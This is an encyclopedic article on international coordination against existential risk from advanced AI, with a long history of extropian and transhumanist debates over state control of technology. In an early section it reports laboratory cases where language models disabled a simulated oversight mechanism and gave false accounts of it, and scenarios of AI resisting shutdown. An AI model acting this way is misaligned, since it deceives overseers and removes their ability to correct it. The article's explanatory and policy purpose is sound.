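# International coordination to manage existential risk from advanced AI

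## Why advanced AI is treated as an international problem

International coordination on advanced AI means the agreements and institutions through which states would jointly manage the dangers of artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human ability. Proposals range from shared scientific reports to a treaty banning the most powerful systems. Supporters of the stronger proposals think that such systems could kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future, and that no government can prevent this alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) states that avoiding extinction would require "global coordination encompassing all relevant companies and governments". Many AI researchers doubt that the danger is real, and some people who accept it disagree with the proposed remedy.

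In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an *existential risk* as one that threatens to end Earth's intelligent life early or to cause, in the words of the paper *Existential Risk*, "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". By this definition, a permanent tyranny that people could not overthrow would be an existential catastrophe even though humanity survived. A war that killed a billion people might not be one if the survivors could rebuild.

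*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but researchers set different thresholds for it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured across ten equally weighted abilities. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, though both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) reserves "full" AGI for a system that performs roughly all intellectual tasks at expert level or beyond, without help. Two governments could therefore both promise to stop short of AGI and mean quite different things.

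*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Treaty advocates use the word in this sense, but since 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" (SI) as a name for AI in general.

By late 2026 the leading AI systems work as agents, which use software tools to plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human help. Some match or beat human baselines on tests of particular skills, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a largely Chinese-written report from November.

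### What the advocates fear

The people most convinced of the danger regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon. Barnett and Scher (2025) set out this view in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, gives the fullest account of what losing control of AI would involve. In its scenarios, one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Such a system would need the ability to undermine human oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and an opportunity to do so, such as access to cloud computing or a power grid.

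The tendency can arise without malice or instructions from anyone. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that produced the intended behaviour during training but not afterwards. A far more capable system with an unintended goal might resist shutdown or conceal its actions so that it could keep pursuing that goal. Some language models have already done this on a small scale in the laboratory. When told to reach a goal "at all costs", they disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time could not cause a real loss of control. However, their evidence stops before December 2025, and they report that the length of time agents can work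 unaided had been doubling about every seven months.

People could cause mass harm by misusing advanced AI, deliberately or through carelessness, even if the AI works as intended. Biological weapons are the usual example. In 2025, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would help novices make such weapons. It is uncertain how far practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, would still stop a novice.

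War is the route to catastrophe that most obviously involves states. If one country seems close to AI that would give it a decisive military advantage, its rivals have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and sabotage can escalate into war. Military use of AI short of superintelligence also raises concerns. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey on AI in US national security by the Institute for Security and Technology, more than a third of respondents called the lack of international norms for military use "extremely concerning".

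Barnett and Scher add a fourth danger, that the world locks in harmful values or a stable global dictatorship. They rate this risk as middling even under the international halt they favour. A body strong enough to stop AI development everywhere would itself hold a good deal of power.

### How likely experts think it is

Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on loss of control "varies greatly". Some researchers find human extinction plausible. Others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They disagree about what future AI systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them.

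Surveys attach numbers to this disagreement, and the numbers depend heavily on the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers that a panel of AI experts gave in May and June 2026. The question concerned a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert's answers varied with the speed of progress up to 2030:

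| AI progress by 2030 | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The odds of extinction would be lower than these figures, which also leave out any future in which people survive but permanently lose control. Some forecasters who gave low figures expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into adopting protective rules, so their estimates already assume that governments will act.

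*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures from a late-2025 survey of 272 experts. If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the panel put the chance of AI with dangerous capabilities causing catastrophic harm by 2030 at 21.5%. Much of the difference is probably due to the survey's low threshold for "catastrophic", which could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A severe enough cyberattack could cause losses of that size without killing anyone.

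In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high figures (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) that such questions treat researchers as if they could see the future and hide how unsure they are. They instead asked respondents to name the one thing that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation.

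The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud, which is happening now. O'Donovan and colleagues also collected their 4,260 usable responses in mid-2024, before most of the recent progress in AI agents, and fewer than one in ten of the people they invited took part. No experiment can yet settle whose estimate is right, so governments must decide how to respond to a disputed risk of irreversible loss.

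### Why one country might not be enough

The simplest reason for international action is that the harm would fall on everyone. An AI system beyond anyone's control, or an epidemic that someone started with AI's help, would cross borders. People in states with no AI industry would bear the risk without any say over it, and a developer weighing its own gains has little reason to consider their losses. This argument doesn't apply to harms that stay local, as many frauds and breaches of privacy do, because a national regulator can deal with those. It also weakens if the danger is both extreme and obvious, since a government convinced that its own AI project would kill its own citizens has reason enough to stop without a treaty. Coordination adds most when the danger is less clear and each government trusts its own engineers but worries about everyone else's. This is roughly the present situation,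 since the World Internet Conference finds that the conditions that could trigger an existential catastrophe are still poorly understood.

Competition also puts pressure on firms and states to cut safety work. Theorists have built formal models of these *race dynamics*. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one. Bengio and colleagues see the same trade-off between states, particularly when a government believes that others are not taking comparable precautions. A national law can apply the same rule to every firm in the country, but it does not slow competitors abroad.

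How strongly competition pushes developers to neglect safety depends on how much caution would set them back. A firm could be cautious and still win if careful testing took little time or if customers refused to buy unreliable systems. A developer with a long lead could also wait. The expert panel that Saeri and colleagues consulted ranked competition among the five gravest AI risks, with a 16.6% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. The estimate fell to 7% when the experts imagined "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" by organisations and governments. The scenario didn't specify the measures, and some experts may have had international ones in mind, so the lower estimate doesn't show that modest national measures would be enough.

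The technology also crosses borders. People in one country use AI that a company in another country trained. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, and cannot recall them afterwards. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer being able to monitor it, and can remove its safeguards more easily than if the model stayed on a company's servers. Companies also sell specialised AI chips internationally, so if a government restrains its own developers, the chips may go to developers in other countries.

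AI development is concentrated in two countries, which weakens this argument. Bengio and colleagues cite a count in which US developers produced 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 and Chinese developers 24.2%, which suggests that a deal between the two governments could cover most of the field. A single well-placed state can also do a lot alone. It can restrict exports at choke points in the chip supply chain, which *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for new global bodies, classifies as unilateral policy. It can also cut off access to models that run on a company's own servers, though it cannot retrieve weights that have already been published. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 12 June 2026 the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models from the American company Anthropic.

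Finally, a country that regulates AI alone may drive development abroad. Firms can relocate to escape strict rules, a practice called regulatory arbitrage, and continue their work under weaker oversight. Moving can be difficult, though, because building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars and large data centres are hard to relocate. A big market can also spread its rules abroad, because foreign companies that want to sell there adopt its standards and often follow them elsewhere. Lawyers call this the "Brussels Effect", after the European Union's influence on products worldwide. But the effect depends on sales, and a laboratory that built a dangerous system for its own use, or for its government's, would have none to lose. Leading companies already use internal systems more capable than those they offer the public.

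Coordination also has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues mention lost sovereignty, fewer chances to try out different rules, and long negotiations between governments that want different things. A treaty could spread a bad rule everywhere, while a bad rule in one country does limited damage and its neighbours can learn from it.

### How deep coordination could go

Calls for coordination on AI often differ widely in how much they require. Sharing information is the least demanding form. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science panel, for example, does no original research. Its scientists assess published work and report what it supports, and governments are free to ignore their findings. Copying this model for AI would be difficult. *International AI Institutions* relays one critic's point that almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments came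 before the IPCC. AI has no such foundation, and companies keep much of the relevant data to themselves. Even basic reporting is patchy. Of 24 countries that the World Internet Conference examined, fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

Common standards go further, since everyone who follows them does a thing in the same way. For example, companies in many countries voluntarily adopt ISO 14001, a standard for managing an organisation's effects on the environment, and pay outside auditors to certify that they comply. Most of the World Internet Conference's recommendations for AI, such as comparable safety tests and joint incident reporting, involve these two shallower levels of coordination.

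Binding limits prohibit states from doing certain things. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament talks, and all members may share in peaceful nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The halt that Barnett and Scher want would require a similar level of coordination.

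Joint development means states build the technology together. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, pools its members' money to run particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone, and publishes the results. It does not stop anyone from building a rival machine. A CERN for AI would therefore end a race only if its members also agreed to limit their own projects.

Whatever its depth, an agreement needs a legal form and a way to secure compliance. A *treaty* binds the states that ratify it under international law. *Soft law*, meaning declarations, standards and voluntary commitments, is not legally binding, but it can shape behaviour and fill the gap while treaty talks stall. *Verification* is how the parties check that the others comply, and *enforcement* is what they do about a party that does not. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has far more power to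 verify than to enforce. Its inspectors audit countries' records of nuclear material, visit civilian nuclear sites, and install cameras and seals, but they cannot punish violations. When the agency's board finds a state in breach, it reports the matter to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members, who include the United States and China, vetoes them.

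## The extropian case against state authority, 1988 to 2000

The *extropians*, as they called themselves, were among the first people to plan seriously for superhuman machines, and they wanted as little government involvement as possible. They were part of a wider movement, *transhumanism*, which held that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits. They looked forward to indefinite lifespans, machine intelligence and settlements in space. They thought a state strong enough to control such things would probably misuse its power, so a world authority over technology was close to the opposite of what they hoped for.

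### The journal, the institute and the mailing list

In the autumn of 1988 two young philosophers in California, Max More and Tom W. Bell, printed fifty copies of a journal called *Extropy*. The title was coined to mean the opposite of entropy, a growth in intelligence, information and vitality. More's original surname was O'Connor, and Bell used the name Tom Morrow. According to *The Subculture*, a later history of the group, their readers soon included rocket engineers, neurosurgeons and the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. The journal ran for seventeen issues, ending in 1996. Reboil's index of the journal lists articles on cryonics, nanotechnology, digital cash and uploading minds into computers, as well as political essays such as "Deep Anarchy" and "Our Enemy, 'The State'".

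More and Bell also founded the Extropy Institute. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* dates the founding to 1990, though the journal didn't announce the launch until its ninth issue, at least a year later. Much of the movement's debate took place on an email list that started in August 1991. The Observer (1995) described the extropians' T-shirts, special handshake and greeting ("Upward and Outward!"), and traced their politics to the novelist Ayn Rand and the economist Friedrich Hayek.

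Few of these extropians expected to achieve their aims through elections. More's "Deep Anarchy", which Mann excerpts in *Deep Anarchy List*, ridicules anarchists who join political parties hoping to abolish the state from inside.

### Spontaneous order

A *spontaneous order* is a social order that arises from people's voluntary actions, without a central planner. Languages and markets are the standard examples. More took the idea from Hayek, who argued that no planner could run an economy well because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. Much of that knowledge is tacit. As Econlib's *The Power and Pervasiveness of Spontaneous Order* explains, people know how to do things, and know their local circumstances, in ways that nobody else can directly access. Prices let people coordinate without gathering this knowledge in one place. When copper becomes scarce, its price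 rises, and users economise without having to learn why. Norman Barry's essay *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order*, which More listed among his sources, describes a price change as a signal that feeds information back into the system.

More (1991), in *Order Without Orderers*, extended the idea of spontaneous order well beyond economics, to biological evolution, neural networks and the Game of Life, a computer simulation in which a few rules about neighbouring cells generate elaborate patterns. In each case, order arises because the elements follow rules. In a market, the rules are property rights, beginning with self-ownership, and force may be used only against people who violate them. More left open whether protecting those rights required a state.

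By 1996 spontaneous order was the last of five principles in the movement's creed. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) defined it as support for "decentralized, voluntaristic social coordination processes". The extropians therefore accepted voluntary coordination but objected to what More called "the technocratic idea of central control by self-proclaimed experts".

The 1991 essay applied this to relations between countries. More hoped that nation-states would eventually dissolve. Until then, he thought, bodies such as the United Nations should exist to restrain coercion between countries and to encourage free trade and movement. He gave them no role in supervising technology, and he dismissed H. G. Wells's vision of a world under scientific planners as a relic. But a state that built a weapon capable of killing everyone would arguably be coercing all the others, so restraining coercion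 could be read to include controlling such weapons.

### Were governments spontaneous too?

In August 1996, someone on the mailing list challenged the principle by observing that everything that happens without a miracle, governments included, is spontaneous in some sense. More replied on 11 August that a kind of spontaneous order had produced governments but that governments were not themselves examples of it. Property rights and price signals order a market, but he saw no comparable rules at work in the "random circumstances, deliberate brutalities and dominations, false beliefs" behind powerful states.

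Sarah Marr, answering on 12 August, suspected that More was defining the term by what extropians happened to like. More denied this the same day and added that planned orders also had a major place. Two days later he offered corporations as a parallel, since nobody designs the market but it gives rise to firms, which people do design. On 15 August, Peter McCluskey objected to the other half of More's reply, writing that randomness and false beliefs are normal in spontaneous orders. His examples were an ant colony, which organises itself whatever the ants believe, and the evolution of wings, for which nobody can state simple rules.

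McCluskey had the better argument. If states can arise without a plan, as arms races do, then being unplanned is no reason to trust something. More had already granted that some spontaneous orders are bad, so an extropian needs another test to tell the good ones from the rest. On 19 August More told the list that he would drop the principle, a step he had been considering for well over a year, because most people did not understand the term and it might suggest that extropians approved of every spontaneous order.

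### Five arguments against central control

The extropian case against central control of technology rests on five arguments, scattered across essays, footnotes and mailing-list posts. They do not depend on the word "spontaneous" and survived the quarrel over it.

The argument from knowledge applies Hayek's reasoning to invention. To steer a technology well, an authority would need information that it cannot collect, and what it did collect would soon be out of date. Many independent experimenters, each using what they know, will therefore do better. More argued that people may refuse to hand over their knowledge or be unable to put it into words, and that no amount of data processing would let a planner combine it all. Even official economic statistics need repeated revision, by which time the economy has changed. This argument is strong against a government that tries to plan the course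 of research, but weaker against a prohibition. To forbid something, an authority has to recognise it and find it, which may be hard but does not require knowing the best use of every resource. Hayek also thought that a spontaneous order depended on general rules, and a ban can be a general rule.

Even a regulator who knew enough might have bad incentives. Officials take the blame for visible harm but hardly any for benefits that never arrive, so they will forbid too much. McCluskey suggested that the United States got its Food and Drug Administration (FDA) this way, because congressmen reacted to headlines, and deaths from bad drugs make headlines more easily than deaths from the lack of good ones. In *Privately Produced Law*, Bell (1991) pointed to scholars who used public choice theory, the economics of self-interest in politics, to criticise the "perverse incentives created by state legal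 institutions". Neither writer claimed, as later critics of regulation often do, that the regulated industry captures its regulator. McCluskey's mechanism also implies that politicians who follow the headlines would be too lax about a catastrophe that has never happened, because it makes no headlines.

Bell used English history to support the fear that a strong state is itself a great danger. In Anglo-Saxon England, groups of ten or twelve people pledged surety for one another's conduct, and courts mostly relied on the consent of both sides. Kings helped weak plaintiffs bring strong offenders to court, and took a surcharge on the fine. Then the threat of Danish invasion concentrated power in the country's defenders. King Alfred claimed the surcharge for every assault in his kingdom, at first without much success, and three centuries later Henry II's travelling judges also collected taxes.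 The general argument is that a protector must be stronger than anyone it restrains, and rulers with such strength extend its use, so people who create an authority to meet one danger acquire another. Bell added that rival jurisdictions had protected liberty, because a serf could run to the town court and a vassal to the king's. A world authority would leave no rival court to run to. But Bell's history is awkward for his own side, because the decentralised system lost when its voluntary courts could not stop kings who could tax and kill.

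The extropians could turn to Eric Drexler for the claim that bans leave a technology to the least scrupulous. Drexler was the engineer whose *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced many of them to nanotechnology. On this argument, someone will pursue any technology that promises great power, and a ban restrains only those who obey it, so it hands the lead to those who don't. Drexler was thinking of countries, and expected research that the democracies abandoned to go on elsewhere. This is a serious objection to a ban in one country, but a weaker one to a ban that every country accepts and can check. People who later called for a treaty on AI started from the same premise.

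In a footnote to his 1991 essay, More wrote that the FDA's restrictive policies caused many thousands of premature deaths a year, citing the economist Milton Friedman. His reasoning was that some patients die while treatments that could save them await approval. Delay mattered even more to people who expected medicine to defeat ageing, because anyone who died a year too early might miss an indefinitely long life. A full count would also include the people a regulator saves by keeping bad drugs off the market. More's main concern, though, was the freedom to experiment on oneself. People who do that have chosen the risk, whereas an engineered epidemic also kills people who have not. In the 2020s, accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, again argued that delay causes deaths.

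### Technology that could kill everyone

The extropians did know about such technologies, mostly from Drexler. *Engines of Creation* describes assemblers, hypothetical molecular machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. A self-copying machine that escaped into the environment and fed on living things might destroy the biosphere, an outcome known as "grey goo". Drexler expected states to use the same technology for conquest and oppression.

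His precautions were mainly technical. Researchers could work in sealed laboratories that destroyed their contents if anyone broke in, and could give outsiders only limited assemblers that were unable to copy themselves. For the longer term he proposed "active shields", automated defences that would find and attack dangerous replicators much as an immune system attacks bacteria. The shields had to be built before the threat arrived, and Drexler gave governments a role in this. He wanted the democracies to cooperate, keep their technical lead and use it for defence. More put the book on the movement's reading list, but noted that a listing did not imply full agreement.

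Many extropians liked the shields better than the governments. Keith Henson, who also wrote for *Extropy*, accepted in *They Haven't Got a Clue*, a 1992 article for a cryonics magazine, that Drexler had made a strong case for controlling nanotechnology, but he doubted that any state was competent to do it. He reasoned that people who love advanced technology go and work on it, leaving government to others, and wrote that dealing with government was often like dealing with "a brain-damaged elephant". His evidence came from experience. In 1988 a county coroner's office had seized the computers of Alcor, a cryonics organisation, along with its members' email. The members sued under a federal privacy law that the county seems not to have understood, and settled for $30,000. This is a thin basis for predictions about nanotechnology, particularly as Henson exempted the armed forces, the part of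 government most likely to handle a dangerous new weapon, from his judgement.

Others on the list took the military's involvement for granted, including the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg, who called it a virtual certainty in March 2000. He worried instead that governments would withhold or suppress defensive nanotechnology for the sake of national security, though it reassured him somewhat that the leading technological nations were democracies. In his reply, Billy Brown (2000) went through the threats one at a time and offered "nanotech immune systems" as the defence against artificial pathogens and grey goo. The economist Robin Hanson had raised the possibility of private defence systems in a 1996 discussion of how nanotechnology would affect property and the state. *Extropy* also ran a forum on "Nanarchy", meaning automated police and defence, with Drexler and Hanson among the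 contributors.

All of these proposals assume that defence can keep up with attack, but it may not. According to a 1999 post on future crime, it was "just too early to say" which side would win. Private firms would also tend to supply too little of a shield against grey goo, because it protects even people who refuse to pay for it.

More also favoured some less technical decentralised remedies. In computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, players who met repeatedly learned to cooperate, because each could punish the other's cheating later. From this, More inferred that longer lives would make people, and even governments, warier of violence. He also liked Hanson's proposal for betting markets on disputed scientific questions, such as when nanotechnology would arrive, as a guide for policy. Both ideas suit ordinary risks but fail for extinction, because the victims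 cannot retaliate and nobody is left to collect on the bet. Compensation, which More and Bell both wanted to make central to the law, fails for the same reason.

In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy drew the opposite conclusion from the same dangers and called on researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work. Max More later answered such calls with his Proactionary Principle, a defence of the freedom to innovate.

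### Private law and its doubters

Bell proposed a market in law as an alternative to the state. People would subscribe to competing legal systems, as they do to insurers, and private courts would earn business by giving judgements that others respected. Extropians discussed "privately produced law" so often that they abbreviated it to PPL. They also tried out competing legal codes, apparently among themselves. The *Cyphernomicon*, a guide to the ideas of a related group of cryptography enthusiasts, records that the experiment was not very successful.

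Enthusiasts for private law disagreed about where it would lead. Bell quoted the economist David Friedman's prediction that a market in law would protect individual rights, because people would pay more to be left alone than others would pay to interfere with them. Hal Finney (1997), a programmer who had written for the journal on electronic cash, was less sure. He wrote that if most people despised a libertarian principle, living under it might become prohibitively expensive. By the same reasoning, a majority frightened of a technology could pay to have it banned.

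Hanson accepted a larger role for the state. In *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, an undated essay, he proposed that private firms should make and enforce law under the supervision of a central government. The government would act as an antitrust authority, because the worst danger from private legal systems was large-scale collusion that led to war or tyranny. Hanson also thought that defence against invasion was especially hard to provide privately, and that it overlapped with the antitrust role. His proposal keeps most of the decentralisation that More wanted but accepts that somebody must be strong enough to stop the largest dangers.

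### From "Spontaneous Order" to "Open Society"

More first planned to replace "Spontaneous Order" with "Self-Ownership", which still included free markets and spontaneous order in a September 1996 outline. On 21 October 1998 he announced a near-final version 3.0 that used the milder "Open Society" instead. The phrase recalls the philosopher Karl Popper, who defended societies that can criticise and correct their own institutions.

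In 1996 More had described humanity as "evolving away from tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards a system of power shared among autonomous individuals. He dropped this passage from the 1998 *Extropian Principles*, in which he endorsed the rule of law and valued governments and their laws only as "means to happiness and progress". He now wrote that extropians could pursue their goals in many kinds of open society, though not under theocratic, authoritarian or totalitarian rule. He still rejected central control by experts, but added the word "coercive" before "central control". He also credited "an effective economic system", rather than "the market price system", with conserving resources.

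Later scholarship describes this as More's move from libertarianism to liberalism as transhumanism reached a wider public and met new ethical questions. He still wanted social reform to be piecemeal and consensual, and his 2003 revision, *Principles of Extropy*, was still "leery of coercive political solutions". But an extropian who followed the 1998 text could judge a law, or even an international agreement, by whether it kept society open and helped it progress, and did not have to reject it simply because it came from a state.

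## Transhumanists who turned to global governance, 2000 to 2019

In April 2000 *Wired* magazine published *Why the future doesn’t need us*, an essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) asked researchers to abandon the most dangerous parts of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. This *relinquishment*, as he called it, meant limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Most transhumanists rejected his remedy, but over the next two decades several of them came to share his fear, and some concluded that only international institutions could deal with the danger.

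### Joy's proposal and the replies

Joy feared these three technologies more than nuclear weapons because their products, such as engineered viruses or replicating machines, could copy themselves. The technologies also required no rare materials or large facilities, so a small group with the right knowledge could do damage that previously only a state could do. And companies were developing them for profit, which made the dangerous work hard to separate from the rest.

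Joy rejected Drexler's active shields, an artificial immune system for the biosphere, because they could malfunction, as natural immune systems do, and attack the living things they were meant to protect. He thought any defence strong enough to work would be about as dangerous as the threat.

Joy's model for relinquishment was the 1969 American decision to give up biological weapons, which led to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972. The weapons were hard to invent but easy to copy, so a country that perfected them would eventually arm its enemies. Joy called verifying relinquishment "a difficult problem, but not an unsolvable one". It would take inspections on an unprecedented scale, online as well as in laboratories, and scientists willing to report their colleagues. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

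The BWC was a weaker example than Joy made it sound. It had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme for about two decades. Americans were probably still safer for not having developed the weapons further. But a ban that a great power can break unnoticed for that long is a poor model for controlling a technology if one violation might be fatal.

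Max More replied within weeks in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), calling relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling". He argued that six billion people would never agree to forgo such large medical, material and military benefits, and that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. Like Drexler, he thought a partial ban would leave development to the least scrupulous. He therefore wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and work on defences. He accepted voluntary limits on particular designs, such as building nanomachines to stop working without a rare ingredient. He also granted that transhumanists had to keep working on the danger of runaway AI.

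More and Joy disagreed about values as well as facts. More wrote that he found "mere survival ethically and spiritually inadequate", and that relinquishment might be the wrong choice even if it improved humanity's odds of survival. A person can reasonably accept that risk for himself, but it is harder to justify accepting it for other people who haven't been asked.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, thought the technologies were coming regardless. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos objected to Joy that people can't foresee which technologies they will regret. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* excerpts his argument that people still can't say whether cars have been good for society on balance, yet Joy wanted such judgements in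 advance. This is close to Hayek's argument from knowledge. It works well against banning a technology with mixed effects, like the car, but less well against banning something that might kill everyone, because that decision depends on whether the risk is credible and not on a full account of costs and benefits.

### The Proactionary Principle

After the Extropy Institute's Vital Progress Summit in 2004, More turned his reply into a general rule. He opposed the *precautionary principle*, which many environmental treaties contain in some form. Strong versions call for precautions even before scientists have established that an activity causes harm, and require the people who propose the activity to prove it safe. In *The Proactionary Principle*, More instead put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. He said they should also count the benefits that a restriction would forfeit,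 treat natural and technological risks alike, and keep any limits in proportion to the likely harm. He preferred compensation and repair to prohibition, and wanted people to learn by acting as well as by planning. The 2005 revision adds that decision-makers should revisit each decision once conditions may have changed.

Max More's Proactionary Principle has conflicting implications for extinction risks. It ranks immediate threats above distant ones, more certain threats above less certain ones, and proven threats above hypothetical ones. In 2005 all three rules put superintelligence near the bottom. But it also ranks irreversible harms above temporary ones, which would move superintelligence to the top, and More did not say how to weigh these criteria. He allowed restrictions only where a harm had "both significant probability and severity", so someone who considers a 1% chance of extinction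 significant could use his principle to justify strict controls on AI.

### When one error is final

Nick Bostrom came from the same movement and had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, he thanked both Joy and Robin Hanson for their help and argued that trial and error, the usual way of managing danger, cannot work when a single error is final. People learned to handle epidemics, cars and nuclear reactors by studying what had gone wrong and changing their rules or machines. After an existential disaster, nobody is left to do this, or the survivors can no longer recover. People therefore have to anticipate the danger from theory and pay for precautions against something that has never happened.

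This undercuts much of the extropian case. More and Hayek trusted decentralised orders because they discover what works by trying many things and dropping the failures. Bostrom argued that experiments cannot supply the knowledge planners lack if a failed one kills everyone, though he did not claim that planners know more than Hayek supposed. Countries, like private firms, will also provide too little protection if others can benefit without paying, so Bostrom wanted an international framework to share the cost. He wrote that respect for national sovereignty was "not a legitimate excuse" for failing to act against a major existential risk.

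He thought the chance of an existential disaster was at least 25%. He based this on personal judgement rather than calculation, and added that even a 1% chance would deserve serious attention. In one of his scenarios, now a standard example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

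Bostrom's most drastic advice in *Existential Risks* concerned countries that refuse to cooperate. He imagined that a laboratory had just built the first general-purpose nanotechnological assembler, that destructive replicators were much easier to make than defences against them, and that other laboratories would soon catch up. He wanted temporary limits on the use of assemblers, with thorough monitoring but no outright ban. Buying off the holdouts might fail, because strategic bargaining could make it impossible to bring them all in. A coalition would first try to persuade them. If that failed, it would threaten force and finally use it, though no more than necessary, and it might compensate the people of the country it attacked.

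Whoever attacks on these grounds has to be right about the science before there is visible proof. The year after Bostrom's paper appeared, the United States invaded Iraq, partly to remove weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. A target with nuclear weapons could also retaliate, so the attack might itself start a catastrophe. Bostrom treated such an attack as a last resort and hoped nobody would face the choice, but he gave no procedure for deciding when the evidence was good enough.

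In 2002 Bostrom, the philosopher who defined existential risk, put more weight on a policy that needs less agreement, which he called *differential technological development*. Governments and funders would slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that vaccines, for example, arrive before the pathogens they protect against. Bostrom doubted that any ban could completely stop a commercially valuable technology that needed no rare materials or large factories. He also wanted superintelligence early, so he was not asking governments to hold back AI. He reasoned that superintelligence could help with other dangers such as nanotechnology, whereas having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

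He also listed a harmful world government among the existential risks and described two forms it might take. In one, a religious or ecological movement takes over the world, uses surveillance to make itself impossible to overthrow, and ends technological progress. In the other, a small group that controls the first superintelligence permanently imposes its own values on everyone.

### The singleton

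An appendix to the same paper introduced Bostrom's most influential idea about world order, the *singleton*, an arrangement in which one agent has no rivals at its own level. Bostrom imagined a distant future in which digital minds can copy themselves instantly. Minds that spent all their resources on growth would outcompete those that spent some on play, art or anything else people value. One society could tax the minds devoted to growth to protect the rest, but it would then lose ground to societies that did not, so only a singleton could keep the protection in place.

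Bostrom (2006) developed the concept of a singleton separately in *What is a singleton?*. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and effectively control the major features of its domain. A world democracy, a dictatorship, a dominant AI or a set of global norms strong enough to be self-enforcing would all qualify. A good singleton is attractive because it could solve coordination problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve.

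Bostrom defined a singleton as permanent, able to defeat every challenge to its supremacy. It could stop an arms race for good, but if it were cruel or mistaken, nobody could remove it. Existing international bodies fall far short of this power. The IAEA, for example, cannot even prevent a state from leaving the NPT. An AI treaty would create a singleton only if it came with enforcement powers that no treaty has ever had.

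### Hughes and the lessons of arms control

James Hughes, a sociologist at Trinity College in Connecticut, proposed something closer to an ordinary regulator, but with unusual powers. He had been executive director of the World Transhumanist Association and belonged to the movement's democratic left. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) agreed with Joy about the dangers but thought that governments would never adopt a ban and shouldn't want one. The same research yields medicines, clean energy and weapons. Scientists need to work with dangerous pathogens to develop vaccines against them, and a country that gave up the work would be defenceless against one that cheated. Better technology also helps protect people from natural epidemics and asteroids. Hughes shared More's concern about ageing and expected research on it to save billions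 of lives.

He was equally dismissive of leaving the matter to industry, scientists or individual governments. He welcomed codes of conduct and national rules because they could provide more time, but they cannot constrain a company or state that declines to follow them. The market would not provide protection either, because few investors want to pay to guard against a hypothetical apocalypse.

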